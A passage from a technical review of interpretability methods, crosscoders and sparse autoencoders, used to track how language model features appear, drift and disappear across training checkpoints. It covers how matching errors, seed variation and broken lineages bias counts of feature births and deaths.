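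Ge and colleagues suggest that the model spends its first 1,000 steps learning how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. During these steps, its predictions approached the true frequencies, and the loss came close to the lowest value achievable from those frequencies alone. Sparse features then formed as the loss fell further.

Most emergent features persisted once formed, with a norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) fall at step 1,000 or later, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 and reaches 60% has lasted almost to the end of training. Because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, counting them can also misrepresent how long a feature lasts. A feature present from step 1,000 to step 9,000 would appear at 28% of the checkpoints but cover only about 6% of training.

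More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 random emergent features from 1 (a single token) to 5 (a rich theme across varied contexts). The ratings had a modest correlation of 0.309 with the time of the peak, accounting for about 10% of the variation. The order was clearer among known feature types in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

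Ge and colleagues also found the two-phase pattern in GPT-2 and in two more Pythia-160M models trained from different random starting points. The pattern remained when they used educational web pages as the sample text, and when they used 16 checkpoints instead of 32.

### Checking the norms and the reconstruction

These findings depend on decoder norms measuring how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature. To test this, Ge and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each feature at each checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activation alone, whether the crosscoder feature fired. If the checkpoint represents the feature clearly, the classifier should make few errors. In a 6,144-feature crosscoder, the correlation between classifier error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across features.

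This supports using the norm to tell whether a checkpoint represents a feature at all. It gives weaker support for interpreting small changes in the norm, because most emergent features have low norms before step 1,000 and much higher ones afterwards. That difference alone could produce a strong correlation even if the norm tracked later changes poorly.

Ge and colleagues also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint with the same settings. The crosscoder explained about as much variance as these autoencoders at each checkpoint with a similar number of active features, and its trade-off between sparsity and accuracy was slightly better at the final checkpoint. So sharing one list of firing strengths across pretraining did not noticeably harm reconstruction, although good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features have the right identities.

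### Linking features to task performance

Ge and colleagues then asked which features the models used for particular tasks. One was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The teachers near the desk are". They compared each sentence $x$ with a version $\tilde{x}$ in which the subject's number was swapped, and scored each feature by

$$\text{attr}_i = \left[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\right]\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

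where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb. If a feature's strength changes from 1 to 3 and each unit raises $m$ by 0.2, its score is 0.4. Because the slope can vary with the firing strength, they averaged it over ten points.

Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features for the phrase between the noun and the verb. Three of these later features were each the most important at different times, which suggests that the model replaced parts of its method while continuing to do the same task. Removing a few dozen of the highest-scoring features disrupted performance, and keeping only those features largely restored it. Random features had far less effect. In one task, however, the model had to work out which of two people received an object, and removing the top features damaged performance but keeping only those features was not enough to restore it.

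Bayazit and colleagues studied verb agreement in more detail with three models of about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed most:

| Model | Tokens seen at each checkpoint | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | Accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | Activations kept changing after accuracy levelled off |
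| BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Accuracy jumped at 6 billion, by different amounts in different languages |

Each crosscoder covered two or three of these checkpoints and had 16,384 features. An existing way to compare two checkpoints is the *relative decoder norm*:

$$\text{RelDec}_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{c_2}\rVert_2}{\lVert d_i^{c_1}\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{c_2}\rVert_2}$$

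A value near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the first checkpoint, 0.5 means both contain it equally, and a value near 1 means it belongs mainly to the second.

Bayazit and colleagues wanted to measure how much each feature mattered to the task, so they used its *indirect effect*. This is the change in the model's preference when the feature's firing strength is set to zero:

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct}), \qquad \text{IE}_i = m_{\text{feature } i \text{ zeroed}} - m$$

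Suppose a model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2 after "The octopi". Then $m$ = log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.10. If zeroing a feature makes both probabilities 0.4, $m$ rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.10. A positive value means that the feature was helping. Zeroing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated all the effects together from gradients. The *relative indirect effect* then compares checkpoints:

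$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|}{|\text{IE}_i^{c_1}| + |\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|}$$

If a feature's indirect effect is 0.3 at the first checkpoint and 0.9 at the second, its relative indirect effect is 0.75. For three checkpoints, the measure is a list of three shares that add up to 1. The measure uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next scores 0.5, the same as one that helps equally at both.

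### Following one feature through Pythia-1B

One feature in Pythia-1B fires on plural nouns ending in "-ists", such as "capitalists", and raises the probability of a plural verb. Its history runs through three of Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders:

| Checkpoints in the crosscoder | Feature number | Relative indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million and 1 billion tokens | 10,069 | 0.91 |
| 1 billion and 4 billion tokens | 7,616 | 0.37 |
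| 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens | 4,897 | 0.45, 0.41, 0.14 |

The feature's effect grew about tenfold between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, then fell to about a third of that level by the end of training. A more general feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers", had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the same three points. The model apparently came to rely less on a particular word ending and more on a broader category.

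A crosscoder makes matching unnecessary among the checkpoints it was trained on, but features from separate crosscoders still have to be matched. The feature has a different number in each crosscoder, and only the similar written descriptions connect the three rows. Between 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, the effect falls by about 40% in the two-checkpoint crosscoder but by 9% in the three-checkpoint one.

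Bayazit and colleagues found a similar shift towards general features in the other models. In OLMo-1B, new grammatical features appeared even after accuracy had mostly levelled off. BLOOM-1B had separate features for some languages early in training. It later developed more features that worked across several languages, including one for relative pronouns such as "that" and "que". Sharing increased most among languages written in the Latin alphabet. The features Hindi shared with the other languages were mostly for punctuation and brackets.

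To check the relative indirect effect, they took the ten most important features for each of four agreement tasks, zeroed them one at a time, and measured how much more this changed the model's preference at one checkpoint than at the other. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with this result.

| Model | Relative decoder norm | Relative indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.787 | 0.945 |
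| OLMo-1B | 0.843 | 0.952 |

The decoder norm did worst between Pythia's two earliest checkpoints, with a correlation of only 0.316 on one task. However, the comparison favours the indirect effect because it estimates what happens when a feature is zeroed. Its high correlation mainly shows that the gradient estimate is accurate.

The dictionary also reconstructed activations from later checkpoints less faithfully. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia-1B's activations with the reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The dictionary may therefore not have captured some of what the final model used for the task.

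### Why a feature's importance can differ from its norm

The decoder norm measures how strongly a feature is present in an activation, but the feature's effect on the answer also depends on what later layers do with it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a readout vector $r$, the direction that a later part of the network uses to detect the feature. The signal that part receives is proportional to $r \cdot d$, where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector. If $r$ = (1, 0) and training turns $d$ from (1, 0) to (0, 1), $r \cdot d$ falls from 1 to 0 while the norm stays at 1, so the feature is still present but that part of the network no longer detects it.

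*Learning to Read Out* gives an example in which the last activation contained the information needed to choose the correct verb before the weights that turn it into a prediction could use that information. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gave the incorrect verb "is" a higher probability than "are". When the researchers kept the same activation but used the final checkpoint's output weights, "are" became more probable.

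A feature can also have equal norms in two checkpoints but be used differently. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning, they found a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two models had very low or even negative similarity. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts differently.

Importance also depends on the task. A feature for French text can have a large decoder norm and no effect on a task about English verbs. Researchers need a task with a measurable outcome to calculate an indirect effect, so this measure suits behaviours they already know to test. They can compute the decoder norm without such a task, and it can help them find features they weren't looking for.

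### Whether crosscoders misalign or split features

Ge and colleagues argue that the training objective discourages two kinds of error in matching features across checkpoints. The first is assigning unrelated concepts to one feature. If a feature stood for passwords at an early checkpoint and recipes at a later one, then whenever it fired on a password, it would add the recipe direction to the later checkpoint's reconstruction and increase the error there. The second is splitting one concept across several features, which wastes space in the dictionary.

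Both arguments are about what an ideal crosscoder would learn. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that having a limited number of features can change what a crosscoder learns. In their toy model, two models shared 500 true concepts and each had 100 more of its own. When the dictionary had only 1,024 features, those exclusive to one model fired unusually often. With 4,096 features and fewer true concepts, exclusive and shared features fired equally often. In comparisons of Claude models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts that seemed unrelated.

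Their explanation is that shared features make better use of limited space. If a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model that contains it, a feature shared by two models has a net benefit of 4 and an exclusive one has a net benefit of 2. An exclusive feature has to cover more to be worth including, so it may combine several concepts. By the same reasoning, a concept present at 20 of 32 checkpoints has 20 times the benefit of one present at a single checkpoint. A behaviour that has just begun to form would then be among the least likely to get a feature that represents it alone. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty and saw no loss of interpretability, so it is unclear how large this effect was in their crosscoders. Modified crosscoders can reduce the problem, and some, such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), are designed for the small changes that narrow fine-tuning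 produces.

Ge and colleagues themselves found exceptions to the argument about splitting. In the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder, features 66,688, 53,542 and 42,307 all fired on long passages of repeated text. Each existed for one continuous period, and the periods did not overlap. A simple count would record separate births and deaths for what may be one concept that gradually changed. After step 2,000, each checkpoint had almost exactly one feature for this concept, but larger dictionaries divided its history among more features.

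They describe such cases as rare and mostly confined to features that fire often. A researcher can look for them by comparing the direction of each new feature with those of features that recently disappeared. Ge and colleagues used a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the cut-off. This check should work better after step 1,000 than across the sharp turn in feature directions around that step.

### Changes that one shared firing pattern cannot show

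A crosscoder cannot directly show functional drift, because all checkpoints share one set of firing strengths. Suppose a feature first fires on every use of "firm" and later only on companies. The crosscoder might represent this as a feature for companies that lasts throughout training and a feature for the other uses that dies. Or it might use one feature for the old pattern and another for the new. Either way, it would not show a single feature whose meaning narrowed.

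Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the second outcome with artificial data. When a concept was present in both models but rarely active on the same examples, the crosscoder represented it as two features, each exclusive to one model. They suggest that fine-tuning could split a refusal feature in this way if the feature also began to respond to the user's prompt.

Ge and colleagues used separate activity thresholds, which help only partly. A feature is active when $z_i$ exceeds $t_i / \lVert d_i^c\rVert_2$, so a checkpoint with a smaller norm needs a larger $z_i$. A smaller norm can therefore remove tokens on which the feature fires weakly, but it cannot add tokens on which the feature is inactive at checkpoints with a larger norm.

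Using each checkpoint's encoder on its own does not solve the problem either, because training only requires the sum of the encoders to be right. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard et al., 2026) tested this on three image models by scoring how well concepts learned in one model carried over to the same numbered features in another. The crosscoder scored 0.794 when all the models contributed to the shared firing strengths and 0.000 when each encoder was used alone. The drop might be smaller for checkpoints of one language model, which are much more alike than three separate image models, but the result is a reason not to treat one encoder's output as that checkpoint's own version of the feature.

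A researcher can check whether a feature has changed what it fires on by comparing activation profiles from separately trained dictionaries, but this introduces matching errors. Another option is to train the crosscoder so that each encoder also works alone. When Dhimoila and colleagues penalised differences between the models' firing strengths, separate encoders scored 0.602. Combining this penalty with other training objectives, such as rebuilding one model's activation from another's firing strengths, raised the score to 0.795. But the penalty would discourage the differences that reveal functional drift, so a small remaining difference would be hard to interpret.

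### Why crosscoders look backward

A crosscoder computes its firing strengths from the activations of every checkpoint, so it describes a training run after the fact. If a crosscoder trained on all 32 checkpoints shows a feature first appearing at step 1,000, the feature may not have been detectable at that step, because later activations helped identify the feature and the tokens it fired on. Researchers should use the feature's early decoder norms to calculate lead time only if the same feature also appears in a crosscoder trained on just the checkpoints available at that point.

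Retraining the crosscoder after every new checkpoint would avoid using information from the future, but it takes a lot of compute. Ge and colleagues report that memory and compute requirements grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Retraining from scratch after each of 32 checkpoints would mean fitting 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 checkpoints' worth of activations, compared with 32 for one crosscoder trained at the end. The features would also be numbered differently in each new crosscoder, so the researcher would have to match them with those in the previous one.

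Extending an existing dictionary takes less compute. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four language models from different families. Half the time during training, a single randomly chosen model determined which features fired, so that the dictionary would later work for each model without the others. The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the average variance explained by four separate ones. The researchers then froze the shared dictionary and attached new models, including further-trained ones, by fitting only a new encoder, decoder and biases for each. Reconstruction was nearly as good as with a dictionary made for the new model, and the existing feature descriptions still applied.

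The same procedure could attach each new checkpoint to the dictionary during a training run without renumbering the features. But like any frozen dictionary, it would have no feature for a concept that forms after the freeze. A developer looking for new behaviours would have to train additional features whenever the reconstruction error on risky text rose.

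## Estimating how many matches are wrong

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can differ in most of their features. If a third of the features at one checkpoint have no match at the next, some or all of those missing matches may come from differences between the dictionaries rather than changes in the model. Before counting unmatched features as births or deaths, a researcher needs to know how often matching fails when the model has not changed.

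### How much dictionaries differ when the model stays the same

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained top-k dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed for the initial weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match features twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

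By this definition, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. The feature pairs fell into two groups, close matches and nearly unrelated features. Using nearest neighbours instead of the Hungarian algorithm barely changed the result.

Many of the unmatched features had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Training more dictionaries recovered some of the missing features, but with nine seeds about 35% of features still appeared in only one dictionary.

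The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as $k$ increased, and rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match rate across five seeds for dictionaries of only 15 features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably individual features reappear. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. Most features reappeared in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. The table compares four kinds of dictionary with similar numbers of active features. "Nearly always" means in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and "almost never" means in at most 5%.

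| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Reappear nearly always | Reappear almost never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Learned thresholds | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k, trained for several values of $k$ at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found L1 dictionaries more stable than top-k ones. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where top-k dictionaries had the highest average similarity between seeds, about 0.80. They tuned each type of dictionary for consistency and averaged the similarities instead of counting pairs above a threshold. Their L1 dictionaries also had many rarely active features, which lowered the average.

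Rare features were less consistent in the top-k dictionaries too. The average similarity was 0.51 for features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Stecher and colleagues' minimum firing rate of 0.5% of tokens (5,000 per million) therefore probably excludes many unreliable features as well as rare but useful ones.

Published rates are a poor substitute for measuring the baseline directly, because they vary widely even for the same layer of the same model. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained top-k dictionaries on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. With $k = 64$, 64% of features had a close match in both of two other seeds, but with $k = 256$, only 3.4% did. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained larger dictionaries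 on the same layer, and fewer than 10% of features had a close match at any value of $k$ they tried.

### Training more stable dictionaries

In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, an L1 penalty improved stability but left more of the activation unexplained. Longer training also helped, but in their main top-k setting, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

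Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the dictionary's weights. By a strict definition, the share of live features common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$, the penalty also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number shared rose only from under 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would have a similar effect.

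*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with an optimisation problem that is solved to find each activation's firing strengths. This takes more computation than a single pass through an encoder. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for directions and 35.9% higher for firing strengths than the average of six other methods.

Some reported gains in stability come from giving every dictionary the same starting weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between seeds for both L1 and top-k dictionaries, and attributes the gains of an earlier method, archetypal SAEs, to shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about SAE Match, because all the Gemma 2 dictionaries it used started from the same seed. Using one seed for every checkpoint may produce more matches, but some may reflect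 the shared starting weights.

### The same-checkpoint control

A researcher measures the baseline by retraining the dictionary at the same checkpoint with another seed and matching the two versions. The text, training length, sparsity, similarity measure, assignment rule and cut-off should be the same as in the comparison between checkpoints. Since both dictionaries are trained on the same model, every unmatched feature is a false birth or death.

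Suppose 35% of features are unmatched between two checkpoints, and 30% are unmatched between two dictionaries trained on the earlier checkpoint with different seeds. In a dictionary of 49,152 features, about 17,200 would seem to disappear between the checkpoints. About 14,700 would seem to disappear even without further training of the model, so there is little evidence that training caused much of the turnover.

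Subtracting 65% from 70% gives only a rough estimate of training's effect, 5 percentage points, because some of the features that the model lost would have gone unmatched anyway. If every surviving feature has the same 70% chance of a match, a 65% match rate implies that 0.65/0.70, or about 93%, of features survived and training removed about 7%.

However, some features are more likely to be matched than others. In the extreme case, 70% of features always match if they survive, and the other 30% never match, even if they survive. If 35% of the dictionary is unmatched, training must have removed 5% of the dictionary from the first group, but it could have removed all or none of the second group, since those features go unmatched either way. The true loss could be anywhere from 5% to 35%, even if every accepted match is correct.

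The baseline can differ between checkpoints, so the control is worth running at both, especially if a layer has changed drastically, as layer 11 of Pythia-160M did. Training two dictionaries with different seeds at each checkpoint gives one comparison between seeds per checkpoint and four comparisons between checkpoints. The spread of those four shows how much the result depends on the seed.

Step 0 of pretraining needs particular care. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable features fell sharply. Some births just after step 0 may therefore be recorded only because the step 0 dictionary would not have matched even another dictionary trained on the same checkpoint. Scores for automatic descriptions do not reveal this problem, since features of the random model could still score well.

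The order of the training data also matters. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same order across seeds, which probably makes dictionaries easier to match. If the dictionaries for two checkpoints are trained on data in different orders, the control dictionaries should be too.

### Estimating error rates from feature similarities

The control gives an overall failure rate but does not show which matches are wrong. To estimate which ones are, a researcher can adapt the mixture model that CellReg uses for neurons. The researcher measures how similar each feature in one dictionary is to its best candidate in the other. The histogram of these similarities includes both features whose best candidate is a true counterpart and features that have no counterpart.

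Let $\pi$ be the share of features with a true counterpart. Let $F_{\text{same}}(\tau)$ and $F_{\text{diff}}(\tau)$ be the shares of the two groups whose similarities fall below a cut-off $\tau$. The cut-off misses a share $F_{\text{same}}(\tau)$ of true matches. Among the matches it accepts, the share that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,[1-F_{\text{diff}}(\tau)]}{\pi\,[1-F_{\text{same}}(\tau)] + (1-\pi)\,[1-F_{\text{diff}}(\tau)]}$$

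CellReg has to infer both curves from one histogram, but for features a researcher can estimate the "different" curve separately. Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves the angles between its own features but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No feature then had a match above 0.7. A researcher who matches features by activation profiles could instead shift one dictionary's profiles by several thousand tokens, which should have a similar effect.

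This test has to include as many candidates as the real comparison does. Two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, but the best of 49,152 random candidates would have a cosine of around 0.15. A random rotation is also an easy test to pass, because real dictionaries contain many related features. The second-best candidate for each feature gives a harder comparison, much as neighbouring cells do in neuron matching.

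With the "different" curve fixed, only $\pi$ and the "same" curve remain to be estimated. A fitting program starts with a guess and calculates the probability that each pair is a true match. It then refits the "same" curve, giving more weight to pairs that are more likely to be true matches, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

In an invented case, 10,000 features are compared and 7,000 have true counterparts. The fitted curves give these results:

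| Cut-off | True matches accepted | Wrong matches accepted | Wrong share of accepted matches | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6,930 | 1,200 | 14.8% | 70 |
| 0.5 | 6,790 | 300 | 4.2% | 210 |
| 0.7 | 6,300 | 30 | 0.5% | 700 |
| 0.9 | 4,200 | 3 | 0.1% | 2,800 |

The best cut-off depends on the purpose. A cut-off of 0.7 might be best for following a known feature through many checkpoints, because a wrong match would attach another feature's history to it. Someone looking for new features also has reason to avoid 0.5, which would match 300 features with no counterpart to unrelated ones, hiding them from the search. But a cut-off of 0.7 adds 700 false discoveries to the 2,970 features that really are unmatched, and someone has to check them.

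Sometimes no cut-off can separate real matches from chance ones. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries with $k = 256$, the real similarities overlapped with those of random pairs, and even a cut-off set from the random pairs matched only 13% to 15% of features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes dictionaries whose reconstruction appeared to have converged but whose decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. It is therefore best to plot the real and random similarity distributions before fitting anything.

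### Where the comparison with neurons breaks down

A mixture model assumes that the two features in each pair are either the same or different. Gerasimov and colleagues show why features can fall in between. They created artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in the same plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the plane but divided it differently, so features from it reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, too, unstable features from different seeds occupied much the same subspace. A feature without a partner may therefore represent part of a subspace that both dictionaries capture.

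The "same" curve also differs between rare and common features. Rare features have lower similarities even when the model is unchanged, so a single cut-off produces more false deaths among them. Fitting a separate curve to each group reduces this bias if both groups have enough features.

The "same" curve also changes with the distance between checkpoints. A neuron's shape stays roughly constant from day to day, but a feature can drift and still survive. Applying the curve from two seeds at one checkpoint to checkpoints far apart will therefore misclassify some drifting features as dead. Refitting the curve for each pair of checkpoints helps, but the model still cannot distinguish a feature that drifted a long way from one that disappeared.

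### Checking matches on evidence held back from the matching

The fitted error rates depend on these assumptions, so they need checking against evidence that the matching did not use. Lim and colleagues matched features by decoder direction, then compared their firing on 1.31 million tokens of held-out text. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for second-best matches and for random features of similar frequency. If the matching already uses activation profiles, the effect of removing each feature provides more independent evidence.

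Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output, then did the same with the matched feature from another seed and recorded $\delta'$. The error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta\rVert^2}$$

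with both sums taken over the same images. A match passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. For example, a second change in the same direction but half the size has an error of exactly 0.25.

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of matches passed, compared with 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. None passed when Li shuffled the partners. Of the 512 pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7. A definition of "shared" based only on weights can therefore include many pairs whose features do different things.

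Li also found a cheaper test that compares what the two features add at the layer itself. If $c$ is the cosine of their decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of their firing strengths across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, the error at that layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

With $r = 1$ and $c = 0.95$, the error is 0.20 if $\rho = 0.95$ but 0.67 if $\rho = 0.70$. With the same limit of 0.25, this test's prediction was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

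Both tests compare features within one model. Between checkpoints of a language model, the layer test would first require aligning the activation spaces. The output test could compare changes in next-token probabilities, since the vocabulary stays the same. But later layers also change during training, so a correctly matched feature could fail this test because the model now uses it differently. Failures would therefore need further investigation, though a pass would be good evidence for a match.

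### How splitting and absorption create false events

Feature splitting occurs when one dictionary uses a single feature for a concept and another uses several narrower ones. If an earlier dictionary has a feature for "passwords and keys" and a later one has separate features for passwords and for keys, one-to-one matching pairs the old feature with at most one of them. The other looks newly emerged, even if the model has represented both concepts throughout.

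Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier work, in which a dictionary has one feature for words that start with "L" and another for the token "lion". The "lion" feature can stop the general one from firing on "lion", which leaves an unexplained gap in the general feature's activation profile.

Suppose the general feature fires with equal strength on 100 tokens in a large sample, and narrower features absorb some of them at the next checkpoint. If 80 remain, the correlation between the old and new profiles is about √0.80, or 0.89. The correlation falls below Horn and Elliott's cut-off of 0.8 once fewer than 64 tokens remain, and below Stecher and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5 once fewer than 25 do. The match would then fail, so the general feature would count as dead, and any narrower features without earlier counterparts would count as births.

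The same-checkpoint control accounts for feature splitting and absorption that vary randomly between seeds, but it can miss systematic differences between dictionaries. For example, if the later dictionary is trained on more code, it may split one code feature into several even though the model has learned nothing new. Keeping dictionary size, sparsity and training text constant across checkpoints reduces this risk.

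A researcher can look for a split by testing whether several later features together reproduce an earlier one. Li did this by fitting a weighted sum of all the features in the other dictionary. The number of passes rose only slightly, from 304 to 345 in one setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in another, so splitting seems to explain few of the failures in these image models. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in their dictionaries, but they note that the usual test was designed for a different part of the model.

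### How errors build up along a lineage

Stecher and colleagues build lineages by chaining matches between consecutive checkpoints, so one missed match ends a lineage. If a surviving feature has a 90% chance of keeping its match at each transition, and the errors are independent, then

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53, \qquad 0.9^{31} \approx 0.04$$

Seven checkpoints have six transitions, so only 53% of lineages would remain intact even if no feature ever died. With 32 checkpoints, only 4% would. Each break also adds a false death and usually a false birth.

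In practice, matching errors are more common for some features than for others. If half the features always match and the other half match 80% of the time, the average match rate at the first transition is still 90%. But 63% of lineages would survive six transitions, and 50% would survive 31. The survivors would mostly be the features that are easiest to match, which is a problem for studies of what makes features last.

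Stecher and colleagues ranked features in Pythia-160M by firing entropy, which is high when a feature's activity is spread over many tokens. Between steps 1,000 and 143,000, 43% of features in the top quarter survived, compared with 0.6% in the bottom quarter. These figures cover five transitions, so match rates of about 84% and 36% per transition would produce the same gap even if no features disappeared. A real difference in survival may well explain part of the gap, but measuring that part requires the match rate between seeds for each quarter.

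Wrong matches accumulate across checkpoints. If 1% of accepted matches are wrong at each transition, about 27% of unbroken lineages across 32 checkpoints contain at least one wrong match. Raising the cut-off for accepting a match reduces these errors but breaks more true lineages.

### Repairing broken lineages

One remedy is to match across gaps. If a feature has no partner at the next checkpoint, the researcher looks for one at the checkpoint after that, and ends the lineage only if the feature is missing from two checkpoints in a row. Suppose each dictionary independently fails to include a surviving feature 10% of the time. Matching across gaps then raises the share of lineages that remain unbroken over six transitions from 53% to 95%, and over 31 transitions from 4% to 76%. But the extra comparisons create more chances for false matches, and a feature that actually vanished for one checkpoint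 will appear continuous.

Training several dictionaries at each checkpoint allows a consensus. With five, a cautious rule would count a feature's death only if the feature appears in all five dictionaries at one checkpoint and in none at the next. If the feature had survived and each dictionary had an independent 70% chance of including it, all five would miss it only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined features from several seeds into one dictionary, keeping those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the combined dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

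Lim and colleagues judge reliability with less computation, using six measurements from a single dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single measurement is how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features that resemble their neighbours more closely are more likely to reappear. The classifier did much worse when they fitted it to briefly trained dictionaries and applied it to fully trained ones, so it would need testing on each new set of checkpoints.

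A drawback of consensus for safety monitoring is that it discards features that only some dictionaries find. Gerasimov and colleagues found that such unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. But they measured this on general text, where a feature for a rare harmful behaviour would also contribute little. A developer could keep the unstable features in a separate list and check any that fire on risky text.

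The third remedy is to cluster features from all checkpoints together. *Tracking longitudinal population dynamics of single neuronal calcium signal using SCOUT* (Johnston, Grieco and colleagues, 2022) describes such a method for neurons. SCOUT calculates match probabilities from several measures of similarity and groups cells from all sessions, with at most one cell per session in each group. It moves or swaps cells between groups as long as this raises the average similarity within groups. It repeats the clustering with different weights on the measures, then clusters once more according to how often each pair of cells was grouped together.

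Clustering features this way would prevent one weak link from determining a whole lineage. Suppose feature A matches B and B matches C, each with a similarity of 0.8, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.3. A chain would join all three, while clustering would count the poor match between A and C against the group. But clustering might also divide a real lineage whose feature had drifted gradually. It also takes more computation, since seven checkpoints have 21 pairs to compare and 32 have 496. Because each group has at most one feature per checkpoint, clustering cannot represent a feature that splits in two.

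## Telling births, deaths, merges, splits and drift apart

One-to-one matching can record only that a feature survived, died or was born. Features can also merge, split or change gradually, and leaving these events out inflates the count of births and deaths. Most of the tests below compare the tokens on which features fire. $T_u$ is the set of tokens on which feature $u$ fires, and $|T_u|$ is its size.

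### A merge that looks like a death

Suppose that in a sample of 20,000 tokens, feature A fires on 100 tokens in passwords and feature B fires on 80 other tokens in encryption keys. At the next checkpoint, a single feature X fires on 170 tokens. A had fired on 95 of these, B on 72, and neither on the remaining 3.

If every feature fires with constant strength, X's activation profile has a correlation of 0.73 with A's and 0.62 with B's. Both pass a cut-off of 0.5, but X can have only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm pairs it with A, so the record shows that A survived and B died, even though X fires on 90% of B's tokens.

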